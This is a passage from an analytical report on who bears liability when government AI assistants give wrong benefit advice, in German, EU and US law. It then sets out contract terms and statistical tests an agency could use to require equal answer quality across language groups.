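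Under the fourth condition, which is the main limit, an agency cannot treat a missing fact as if it existed. The employment agency's instructions give the example of a grant for people who start a business. If bad advice made someone apply late, the agency can accept the application as on time, but it cannot act as if the person had already started the business. Richmond might therefore have lost this claim in Germany too, because he had earned too much.

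Elena's case falls somewhere in between. She would argue that she missed a deadline, which the agency can excuse. The agency might reply that a report of earnings, like registering as unemployed, is a statement of fact that it cannot backdate. If she won, her higher pay in March would still reduce her benefit as if she had reported on time, but she would not lose more for reporting late. The agency can pay such arrears for up to four years.

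These rules have helped foreign residents. In *Bayerisches Landeserziehungsgeld für türkische Mutter* (2006), the Federal Social Court (BSG) considered the case of a Turkish mother who had not applied for a Bavarian child-raising benefit because the law and official practice at the time excluded Turkish citizens. The court held that wrong information from the authority could support a restoration claim.

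It is less certain that a chatbot's answer counts as advice. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages distinguish general information for the public from individual advice, with simple factual answers in between. General information gives nobody an individual right. Haufe, a legal publisher, says advice is typically a private conversation between two people. An agency could argue on that basis that its chatbot only gives general information, as a leaflet does. But Elena asked about her own case, so the reply looks at least like a simple factual answer. A wrong answer of that kind can also support a restoration claim.

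If restoration cannot repair the loss, the claimant can seek damages under section 839 of the Civil Code. This requires proof that an official acted deliberately or negligently, and the court reduces the award if the claimant was partly to blame. A damages claim could suit someone like Richmond, whose problem could not be undone by any official act.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

So far, all claims have been against the organisation that ran the assistant. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive allows claims against the companies that made the assistant, if it was marketed on or after 9 December 2026. Products marketed earlier remain under the 1985 rules, which do not clearly cover software.

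The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a person's device or in the cloud. A product is *defective* if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and the specific needs of the group it is meant for. If a hospital buys an assistant for patients who speak little German, the maker could hardly defend dangerous answers in Turkish by showing that the assistant's German answers are safe. The injured person does not have to prove negligence, and the maker cannot exclude its liability to that person by contract.

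Most patients would be unable to prove a defect inside a language model, so the directive makes proof easier. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. In especially complex cases, a claimant who shows that a defect or its causal role is likely can also benefit from a presumption. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

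The directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

| Result of a wrong answer | Can the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient takes a double dose and needs hospital treatment | Yes, including earnings lost because of the injury |
| A patient develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| The answer leads someone to damage their own home | Yes |
| Elena loses her housing benefit | No, because the loss is purely financial |
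| Spanish speakers get worse answers than English speakers | No, because discrimination alone is not covered damage |

A seller could contest even the patient's case by arguing that a wrong dose is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the wrong information did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise states that information is not a product. The patient has a good reply, because a newspaper prints what an author wrote, whereas an assistant's software produces the wrong dose itself. The court has not yet decided the point.

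The patient could sue the company that markets the assistant, and the model's developer if the model was a defective component. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, an importer or authorised representative can be liable. An agency that builds its own assistant may count as a manufacturer, though it could argue that a free public service is not a commercial activity.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped with other losses. It was meant to make fault easier to prove in claims under national law, which in some countries can cover financial loss and discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement,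 and did so that October. Elena would have gained little from the disclosure rule, since her assistant was probably not high-risk, and she would still have needed a national law that gave her a claim.

### Recovering the money from the vendor

If the agency does compensate Elena, its contract with the vendor largely determines how much it can get back. Vendors' standard terms usually contain three protections. A *warranty disclaimer* states that the vendor does not promise accurate answers. A *liability cap* limits what the vendor must pay, often to the fees for the previous 12 months. The third term excludes indirect losses, which a vendor could argue include payments to misled claimants.

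Suppose an agency repays 400 people an average of US$1,500, or US$600,000 in total. If it pays the vendor US$300,000 a year and the liability cap is one year's fees, the public bears at least half the cost. If the exclusion of indirect losses applies, the public may bear all of it. The cap in GSA's new clause would not change this calculation because it applies only to the cost of shutting a system down.

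An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's liability. AI vendors often indemnify customers against copyright claims, but much less often against claims over wrong answers. Even an indemnity for wrong answers may be worth little, because it typically pays only when a third party has a claim against the agency. If *Richmond* and the Tort Claims Act defeat Elena's claim, the agency has no liability for the vendor to cover. An agency that wants to compensate people voluntarily would need an indemnity that expressly covers those payments.

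Some standard contract terms require the customer to indemnify the vendor. American federal agencies generally cannot agree to an open-ended indemnity, because it could commit money that Congress has not appropriated.

Vendors have a fair case for limits on liability. A company that charges a few hundred thousand dollars cannot insure every benefit in a state, and unlimited liability would leave only the largest firms able to bid. It also makes little sense to charge a vendor for the agency's own mistakes. The agency should pay if it supplied an outdated Spanish page and the assistant repeated it accurately, but the vendor is the better candidate if the page was correct and the assistant misstated it. A higher cap for misstated guidance, backed by insurance, would reflect that difference while still limiting the vendor's liability.

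### Can the vendor hide behind the government?

Elena could also sue the vendor directly, though she has no contract with it. State law on purely financial loss can block such a claim, as the Michigan suits showed. A federal contractor has another defence, named after *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940). The government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's land. The company was not liable, because the government had lawfully authorised the work and the company had followed its instructions.

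A contractor's claim to share the government's immunity fails when the contractor departs from the government's instructions. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), an advertising company sent text messages to recruit sailors for the US Navy. The navy had approved messages only to people who had agreed to receive them, and Jose Gomez said he had not agreed. The Supreme Court held that the company did not share the government's immunity if it had broken both the law and the navy's explicit instructions.

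In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (February 2026, reproduced on FindLaw), the court settled what kind of protection *Yearsley* gives. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. Detainees sued over rules that made them clean common areas unpaid, under threat of solitary confinement, and paid them US$1 a day for other work. A trial judge found that the government's contract did not require GEO to adopt these rules. GEO wanted to appeal at once, arguing that it shared the government's immunity and should not have to stand trial.

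All nine justices ruled against GEO. The majority held that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, for which a contractor must show that it acted lawfully and within its authority. The defence does not protect the contractor from trial, and if a court rejects it before trial, the contractor must normally wait until the end of the case to appeal. That gives claimants more bargaining power, because defending a case to the end is expensive. The ruling may also raise the prices contractors charge. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026), written for contractors, expects it to change how they budget and price risk.

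An assistant vendor's liability would depend largely on what the agency had ordered. If officials dictated the wording of every answer about deadlines, the vendor could argue that it had only carried out instructions. If the contract called for answers that match current guidance, giving a wrong deadline would exceed the vendor's authority. A related defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, protects suppliers from some claims over design. It applies when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. Courts have disagreed about how far it extends beyond military equipment. Either defence would be weaker if the agency specified the result it wanted, such as correct deadlines in Spanish, than if it specified the design.

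### Strict liability and the risk of losing the service

*Strict liability* would make the agency pay whenever its assistant misled someone who then lost money, however carefully the agency had tested the assistant. There are good reasons for this rule. The agency chose the assistant and saves staff time by using it. The agency also holds the logs, can correct the error, and can spread the cost over all taxpayers, whereas the person misled may not be able to pay their rent.

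The majority in *Richmond* feared that liability would produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice", because agencies would restrict what they told the public. It thought people who could not afford a lawyer would suffer most. It also expected endless litigation over "real and imagined claims of misinformation". Marshall answered that lower courts had been open to such claims for almost 30 years with no noticeable drain on public funds.

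Some of these fears are weaker for an assistant than for a large staff. The majority doubted that the government could get perfect performance from hundreds of thousands of employees, but an agency can correct one assistant centrally. It can also use logs to expose an invented claim in minutes. But an assistant can give thousands of people the wrong deadline before anyone notices, whereas one employee's mistake would mislead a few callers.

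The threat of withdrawal is most serious for the people the assistant serves worst. Suppose it answers 80,000 questions a year in English and gets 1% wrong, and answers 20,000 in Spanish and gets 5% wrong. If one wrong answer in ten costs someone US$1,000, the agency would owe US$80,000 to English speakers (US$1 per question) and US$100,000 to Spanish speakers (US$5 per question). The agency would have a strong incentive to improve the Spanish answers, but it could also avoid paying the US$100,000 by ending the Spanish service.

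Germany reduces this danger by combining liability with a duty to advise. A German agency that withdrew its chatbot would still have to answer people's questions some other way. The restoration claim also costs less than full strict liability, because the agency mostly pays benefits that the claimant would have received with correct advice. American legislators could similarly require agencies to excuse missed deadlines and other procedural mistakes that their assistants caused, without proof of fault, and to pay further damages only when they were negligent. Elena would get her benefit back, and the agency would not have to insure every decision people make after using its assistant. Richmond's case would remain harder, because paying him meant overriding a limit that Congress had set on purpose.

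## What a contract could require as proof of equal quality

Neither the EU AI Act nor the American purchasing rules set a maximum gap in quality between groups of users, and the court in *Bridges* did not set one for Britain. An agency that wants a limit has to write it into the contract, and few do.

### What agencies ask for now

*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) sorts 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida. Boilerplate made up 77% of them. Only 2.4%, or about 90 provisions, dealt with fairness and accountability, a category that includes bias tests. That is fewer than one for every two contracts. In a separate collection of more than 600 state contracts, the average term was seven years, so an agency that leaves a test out of its contract may wait years for another chance to require one.

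Some of the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed had asked vendors for accuracy by demographic group, and the vendors refused. Staff who got figures often could not interpret them. One privacy manager wondered how anyone could tell whether a reported score was good. Another city bought a chatbot without discussing inaccurate answers with the vendor. Only three of the seven cities had changed their purchasing practices for AI. Cities also "piggyback" by adopting a contract that another government has negotiated, often without changing a word.

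The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies founded by San José, wrote a standard form for vendors called the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. The form asks for their current scores, their product's known biases, and any study of its accuracy or disparate impact. It also asks whether a customer can stay on the current model after an update, but it does not set a pass mark.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed forms. In 21 of them, the vendor reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure but gave no number. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy in internal tests but did not describe the questions. Another, asked about performance, reported the time its product saved. In interviews, vendors often described the form as a way to attract customers, partly because the Coalition makes completed forms searchable. Kuehnert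 and colleagues conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation with a vendor but cannot replace testing.

The Coalition also has a template contract. *Government AI Coalition* (Gehami, Doty and Jacquez, 2024) outlines a draft with headings for performance, algorithmic bias, monitoring and auditing. A procurement guide from the Council on Criminal Justice (2026) tells agencies to demand evidence of bias testing across groups and to choose fairness measures that suit their own work. The buyer still has to do the hard part, which is choosing the measure and the threshold.

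### Model clauses without numbers

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give a buyer more terms to use. Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, in the agency's own environment if the agency asks. Where applicable, the technical documentation must include accuracy for specific groups of people. The agency may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. The agency pays for the auditor, and also covers the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit finds a breach.

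The EU model clauses leave the required accuracy to Annex G, which contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the article on accuracy "an empty shell". He argues that only skilled and well-funded buyers could fill in the annexes properly, and that those buyers hardly need model clauses.

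An assistant that only gives information is probably not high-risk, so an agency buying one would naturally choose the light version described in the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. The 2023 light version had no default terms on audits or corrective action, according to Sanchez-Graells. The agency would do better to start from the full version and delete what it doesn't need. It would also have to add its own terms on acceptance and payment, which the 2023 clauses did not cover.

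The definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the supplier planned for in its first assessment. A supplier that announces regular model upgrades in advance could argue that none of them entitles the agency to an extra audit.

As *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) describes it, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a similar weakness. It required testing for "unintended data biases" but did not prescribe measures or a schedule for checks after the purchase. As its name suggests, the directive is about decisions, so a chatbot that only gives information may fall outside it.

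Zick and colleagues warn that a vendor could satisfy a non-expert by showing equal accuracy for every group, even if the errors harm one group more. Suppose an assistant is wrong 6% of the time in both English and Spanish when people ask whether they qualify for a benefit. Its English errors encourage ineligible people to waste an afternoon applying, but its Spanish errors do more harm because they tell eligible people not to apply, so those people lose the benefit.

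### The questions

A benefits agency that decides to write the missing numbers itself must first choose which groups to compare, using its records of who contacts it. It might use people who write fluent English as the reference group and compare them with people who write halting English, people who write fluent Spanish, and people with little schooling who write in Spanish. It would include the last group because the MIT experiment found that two disadvantages together can do far more harm than either alone.

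The questions should come from real letters, calls and chats, with personal details removed, because a test writer or language model imitating poor English may produce a caricature. Some questions should be ones originally asked in Spanish, because Spanish speakers may ask about things that English speakers don't, such as whether a claim affects their immigration status.

Human translators then write the equivalents in the other language. Machine translation is too inaccurate for this, because in *HealMed* its errors changed some scores by more than the gap an agency might allow.

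Testing with prepared questions also largely meets the objection that equality checks require agencies to collect data on personal traits. But it cannot show whether the assistant treats real users differently because of facts it has stored about them. To check for this, testers could add such facts to invented accounts. Comparing real users by ethnicity would trigger the rules on sensitive data.

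The seller must not see the questions in advance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of simple questions by Google researchers, makes 112 of its 544 questions public and keeps the rest private. A seller that hosts the assistant can also read whatever people type into it, so the agency could send the test questions through the ordinary chat window, mixed in with real traffic, and replace some of them each year.

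### The marking

Caseworkers should mark the answers against a checklist. For the question that Ruth, Minh and Elena asked, the checklist would include the date and the payslips. Markers should not know which version of the question produced an answer. This is easy to arrange for Ruth's and Minh's answers, which are both in English. Elena's answer reveals her language, so bilingual caseworkers should mark English and Spanish answers in random order. If they wrongly failed good Spanish answers 2 percentage points more often than good English ones, their marking alone would create a gap of about 2 points.

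Even trained markers disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams, cites a study in which 28 graders in computing education used the same marking scheme but showed almost no consistency. Two caseworkers should therefore independently mark at least a good share of the answers, and a third should settle disagreements.

Automatic marking is cheaper but can mark down a correct answer because of its form. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) took correct answers to a standard reading test and rewrote them using different conventions but keeping the same meaning. The official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. An exact-match program could fail an answer that gives the date as "10/4" if the reference answer is "10 April".

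A language model handles such variants better. Kelly and colleagues used one to mark answers, and a check by a second model suggested that the first had wrongly rejected about 3% of the answers it failed. But they checked only the failures, and an answer that omits the payslips would be more likely to be among the passes. An agency that uses a model to mark answers should therefore have people check a sample of both the passes and the failures.

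The contract should also weight errors by severity, to address the problem Zick and colleagues raise. Suppose an error that could make someone lose a benefit counts as 10 points, one that causes delay counts as 3, and a trivial one counts as 1. In 100 English answers, the assistant makes one critical error, two that cause delay and three trivial ones, for a total of 19. In 100 Spanish answers, it makes three critical errors, two that cause delay and one trivial one, for a total of 37. Accuracy is 94% in both languages, but the severity total is nearly twice as high in Spanish. Omissions can also be critical errors, as in Minh's case.

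The weights are a judgement about harm and have no correct value. The agency should fix them before it sees any results, ideally after consulting people who depend on the benefits.

### How many questions

Suppose an assistant gets 94% of English questions and 88% of Spanish ones right in a test with n independent questions per language. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

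1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 100 questions per language, the Spanish answers score 6 points worse, with a margin of error of 7.9 points, so they could be anywhere from about 14 points worse to 2 points better. With 1,000 questions per language, the margin shrinks to 2.5 points, so the true gap is probably between 3.5 and 8.5 points.

A contract might require "no significant difference" between the groups, which sounds strict but rewards a small test. The seller fails only if the data clearly show that the Spanish answers are worse, and 100 questions rarely show anything clearly. A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the seller. The two sides agree on a margin, say 3 points, and the seller passes only if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies below it. The table gives the approximate chance of passing under each rule:

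| True accuracy, English and Spanish | Questions per language | "No significant difference" | Non-inferiority, 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% and 88% | 100 | 68% | under 1% |
| 94% and 88% | 1,000 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 94% and 94% | 100 | 97.5% | 14% |
| 94% and 94% | 1,000 | 97.5% | 81% |

Under the first rule, a seller with a poor Spanish product has a reason to ask for as few test questions as possible. Under the second, a small test would fail even a good product six times out of seven, so the seller of a good product has a reason to want a large test.

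The number of questions needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / [m − (p₁ − p₂)]²

Here m is the margin. The value z₁ is 1.96 if the agency accepts a 2.5% risk of passing a product whose true gap equals the margin. The value z₂ is 0.84 if a product that meets the assumed rates should have an 80% chance of passing. With both groups at 94% and a 3-point margin, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1128 / 0.0009, or about 984 questions per group.

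This number depends heavily on the assumptions. If the Spanish answers are really 1 point worse, at 93%, the agency needs about 2,400 questions per group to give the product the same chance of passing. With a 5-point margin and no true gap, about 355 are enough. Sellers will therefore press for a wide margin, and statistics cannot determine how wide it should be. If the assistant answers 20,000 Spanish questions a year, a 3-point gap means 600 more bad answers. The agency has to decide whether it could defend that many to the people who receive them.

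### Paired questions and repeated runs

The formula assumes separate questions for each group. If the agency asks the same questions in both languages, only those the assistant gets right in one language and wrong in the other affect the gap. Suppose it fails 3% of questions in both languages, another 3% only in English and another 3% only in Spanish. Accuracy is still 94% in each, but the agency needs only about 524 questions, each asked in both languages. This number comes from replacing the expression in the first square brackets with the share of questions with mismatched results, here 6%.

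The saving from pairing depends on how often the assistant fails the same question in both languages, and a study by Kelly and colleagues suggests it could be small. They wrote 136 families of four similar questions and asked 18 models each question six times. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.20. If translations behaved the same way, pairing would reduce 984 questions only to between about 790 and 900. Failures on translations might be more strongly correlated, especially if the assistant fails because the agency's guidance is missing a page.

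Repeating a question is much less informative than asking a new one. If the correlation between repeated runs is ρ, then k runs of n questions give about as much information as nk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent answers. With a correlation of 0.8, asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers but only as much information as about 122 separate questions. A seller could report a deceptively small margin of error by counting all 1,000 answers as independent. The contract should require a margin-of-error calculation that treats all versions and runs of a question as one cluster, as Kelly and colleagues did with their families.

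Repetition measures consistency, which average accuracy conceals. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four versions of a question (a "family") correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of 85.8% of families. Small differences between models grew under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

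These figures don't predict how a benefits assistant will perform, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The method would also suit an agency, which could write each question in official terms, everyday terms, hurried English and halting English, then count how often the assistant answers all four versions correctly.

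Suppose two assistants each average 94% across the four versions. The first fails every version of the same 6% of questions, so it gets 94% of the families completely right. The second fails only one version in any family, so its errors affect 24% of the families and it gets only 76% completely right. The second pattern seems to be more common. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one faulty version. If the second assistant's errors were all on the halting version, Minh would get a correct answer 76% of the time and everyone else 100%. A family score can show that wording matters, but the agency still needs the scores for each group to see which groups get worse answers.

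### Several groups at once

With three comparison groups, the seller should have to pass the test for each one. The risk of wrongly accepting a bad result for any one group stays at 2.5%. But a product that treats everyone equally has an 80% chance of passing each test, so if the results were independent, it would pass all three only 51% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,470 questions per group.

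The agency should test each group separately, even if merging them would save money, because a good score for fluent Spanish speakers could hide a bad one for people who write Spanish with little schooling.

### The floor, the gap and the payment

A limit on the accuracy gap between languages is not enough by itself. An assistant that is right 80% of the time in both English and Spanish would pass a 3-point limit, while one that is right 95% of the time in English and 91% in Spanish would fail, even though it serves Spanish speakers better. Critics call this problem *levelling down*, and a seller could exploit it by letting the English answers get worse, which costs less than improving the Spanish ones.

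An accuracy floor for every group prevents the worst of this. The contract can also forbid any update that makes one group's answers materially worse, even if it narrows the gap. And failing the gap test should lead to repairs and lost payment before it leads to switching the service off. The terms might look like this:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Groups | Fluent English, halting English, fluent Spanish, Spanish with little schooling |
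| Test | 1,500 secret questions, each in four equivalent versions |
| Floor | The 95% interval for every group's accuracy lies above 90% |
| Maximum gap | The 95% interval for each gap from fluent English lies below 3 points |
| Severity | No group's weighted errors exceed the reference group's by more than an agreed amount |
| Retest | After each model change, major change of instructions or search, and before renewal |
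| Payment | The agency holds back 20% of the fee, in equal parts for each group, until the product passes |
| Failure | Repair within 60 days, then a new test at the seller's expense |

Dividing the part of the fee that depends on quality equally among the groups matters because dividing it by use would give the vendor little financial reason to fix problems affecting the smallest group. If the annual fee were US$1 million, US$50,000 would depend on the quality of service for each of the four groups.

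The contract should limit retests. A product whose true gap is exactly 3 points has a 2.5% chance of passing one test, but a 12% chance of passing at least one of five. The seller should have to show what it fixed before each retest, and the agency should use new questions each time.

Retesting after each model change is demanding if the seller replaces models often, and GSA's clause may give an agency only 15 days with a minor new version. The agency could run the full test set automatically, have caseworkers mark only the answers that changed in substance, and check a random sample of the rest.

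### Cost and rare languages

The example test produces 6,000 answers. Marking each answer once, at five minutes apiece, takes 500 hours. Having a second person mark one answer in five adds 100 hours. At US$50 an hour, the marking costs US$30,000, or 3% of the roughly US$1 million that Kim and Kesari give as the median value of a state AI contract.

Writing the questions may cost more than marking the answers. Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people found hard, then discarded 115 of the remaining 251 families for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong model answers or variants that changed the task. At that rate an agency would have to draft nearly 2,800 questions to keep 1,500. Questions from real enquiries may need fewer repairs, and the agency can reuse most of them for years.

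A state can afford this, but a town that pays a few hundred dollars a month cannot. Some cities scale their requirements to risk. San José's Digital Privacy Office approves low-risk purchases quickly and reserves impact assessments and testing for high-risk ones, according to Kim and Kesari. The risk rating should depend on the possible harm, though, not on the price.

Equal quality is harder to prove in rare languages because the agency may have only a few dozen real enquiries in Tigrinya and one available translator. With 100 separate questions per group and both groups at 94%, the margin must be about 9.4 points for a product to have an 80% chance of passing. Passing such a test shows only that the service isn't disastrous. The agency could accept the wider margin and publish it. It could also limit the assistant in that language to translator-approved answers about the most common deadlines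 and documents, and send everything else to an interpreter.

### Compared with what?

A seller might object that human staff would fail the same test, which is probably true in some offices, as the Canadian auditors' calls to the tax agency suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, individual volunteers were right 90.8% of the time, even though most people had answered each of the final questions correctly. If the Spanish phone line gives good answers 75% of the time after an hour's wait, an assistant that scores 88% for Elena would help her even though it scores 94% for Ruth.

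Before it buys, the agency can check how well its existing phone line serves each group by asking its own staff a sample of the questions in both languages. If the assistant does better than the existing service for every group, the agency has a strong reason to launch it and address the remaining gap through repairs and payment. Refusing to launch would leave people with the phone line, which may also be unequal.

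Comparing the assistant with no service at all needs more care. Someone who gets a confident wrong answer has no reason to ask a neighbour or visit the office, as they might have done if they had got no answer. The argument that the assistant is better than nothing also fails if the agency later uses it to justify closing the phone line. A contract can't prevent that, but the agency can commit to keeping bilingual staff until the assistant has passed the quality test in live use.

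### Bargaining power and shared tests

A seller may not agree to such terms. One city employee told Johnson and colleagues that companies walk away from a contract because they can easily sell to another city. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands on things like accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

A buyer with little bargaining power should therefore start with the right to test the assistant and publish the results. This asks little of the seller, because the agency writes the questions and grades the answers. It also gives the agency results by group even if the seller refuses to disclose its own. If the buyer also scores bids on the gap in quality between groups, a seller whose assistant is weak in Spanish loses points but is not disqualified. Payment terms are easier to obtain at renewal, when the agency has evidence and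 the seller has a contract to lose. Kim and Kesari propose shorter contracts and a rule that no contract is renewed without a test.

Agencies have more leverage when they buy together. In the state contracts that Kim and Kesari collected, more than four in five went through NASPO ValuePoint, a programme in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. The contracts that states now adopt this way lack a non-inferiority test. If the lead state insisted on one, dozens of governments would get it without having to bargain for it.

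Agencies could also share the questions. Much of the work on a programme such as Medicaid is common to many states, so 20 agencies could split the cost of writing and translating a core set. Slides from the GovAI Coalition (2025) describe a shared collection of 26,900 translated terms and phrases in 15 languages from nine agencies. This is a modest precedent, because the collection is a translation aid and doesn't test answers, but it shows that agencies will pool language work.

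Agencies that share a set of test questions would still each need some of their own, because local deadlines differ and a product that passes in one state may fail with another state's documents and filters. Sellers would also have more reason to seek out a shared set, since a seller that obtained it could tune its product for every customer at once. The agencies would need a trusted body to hold the questions, release a different selection for each test and retire any that leak.
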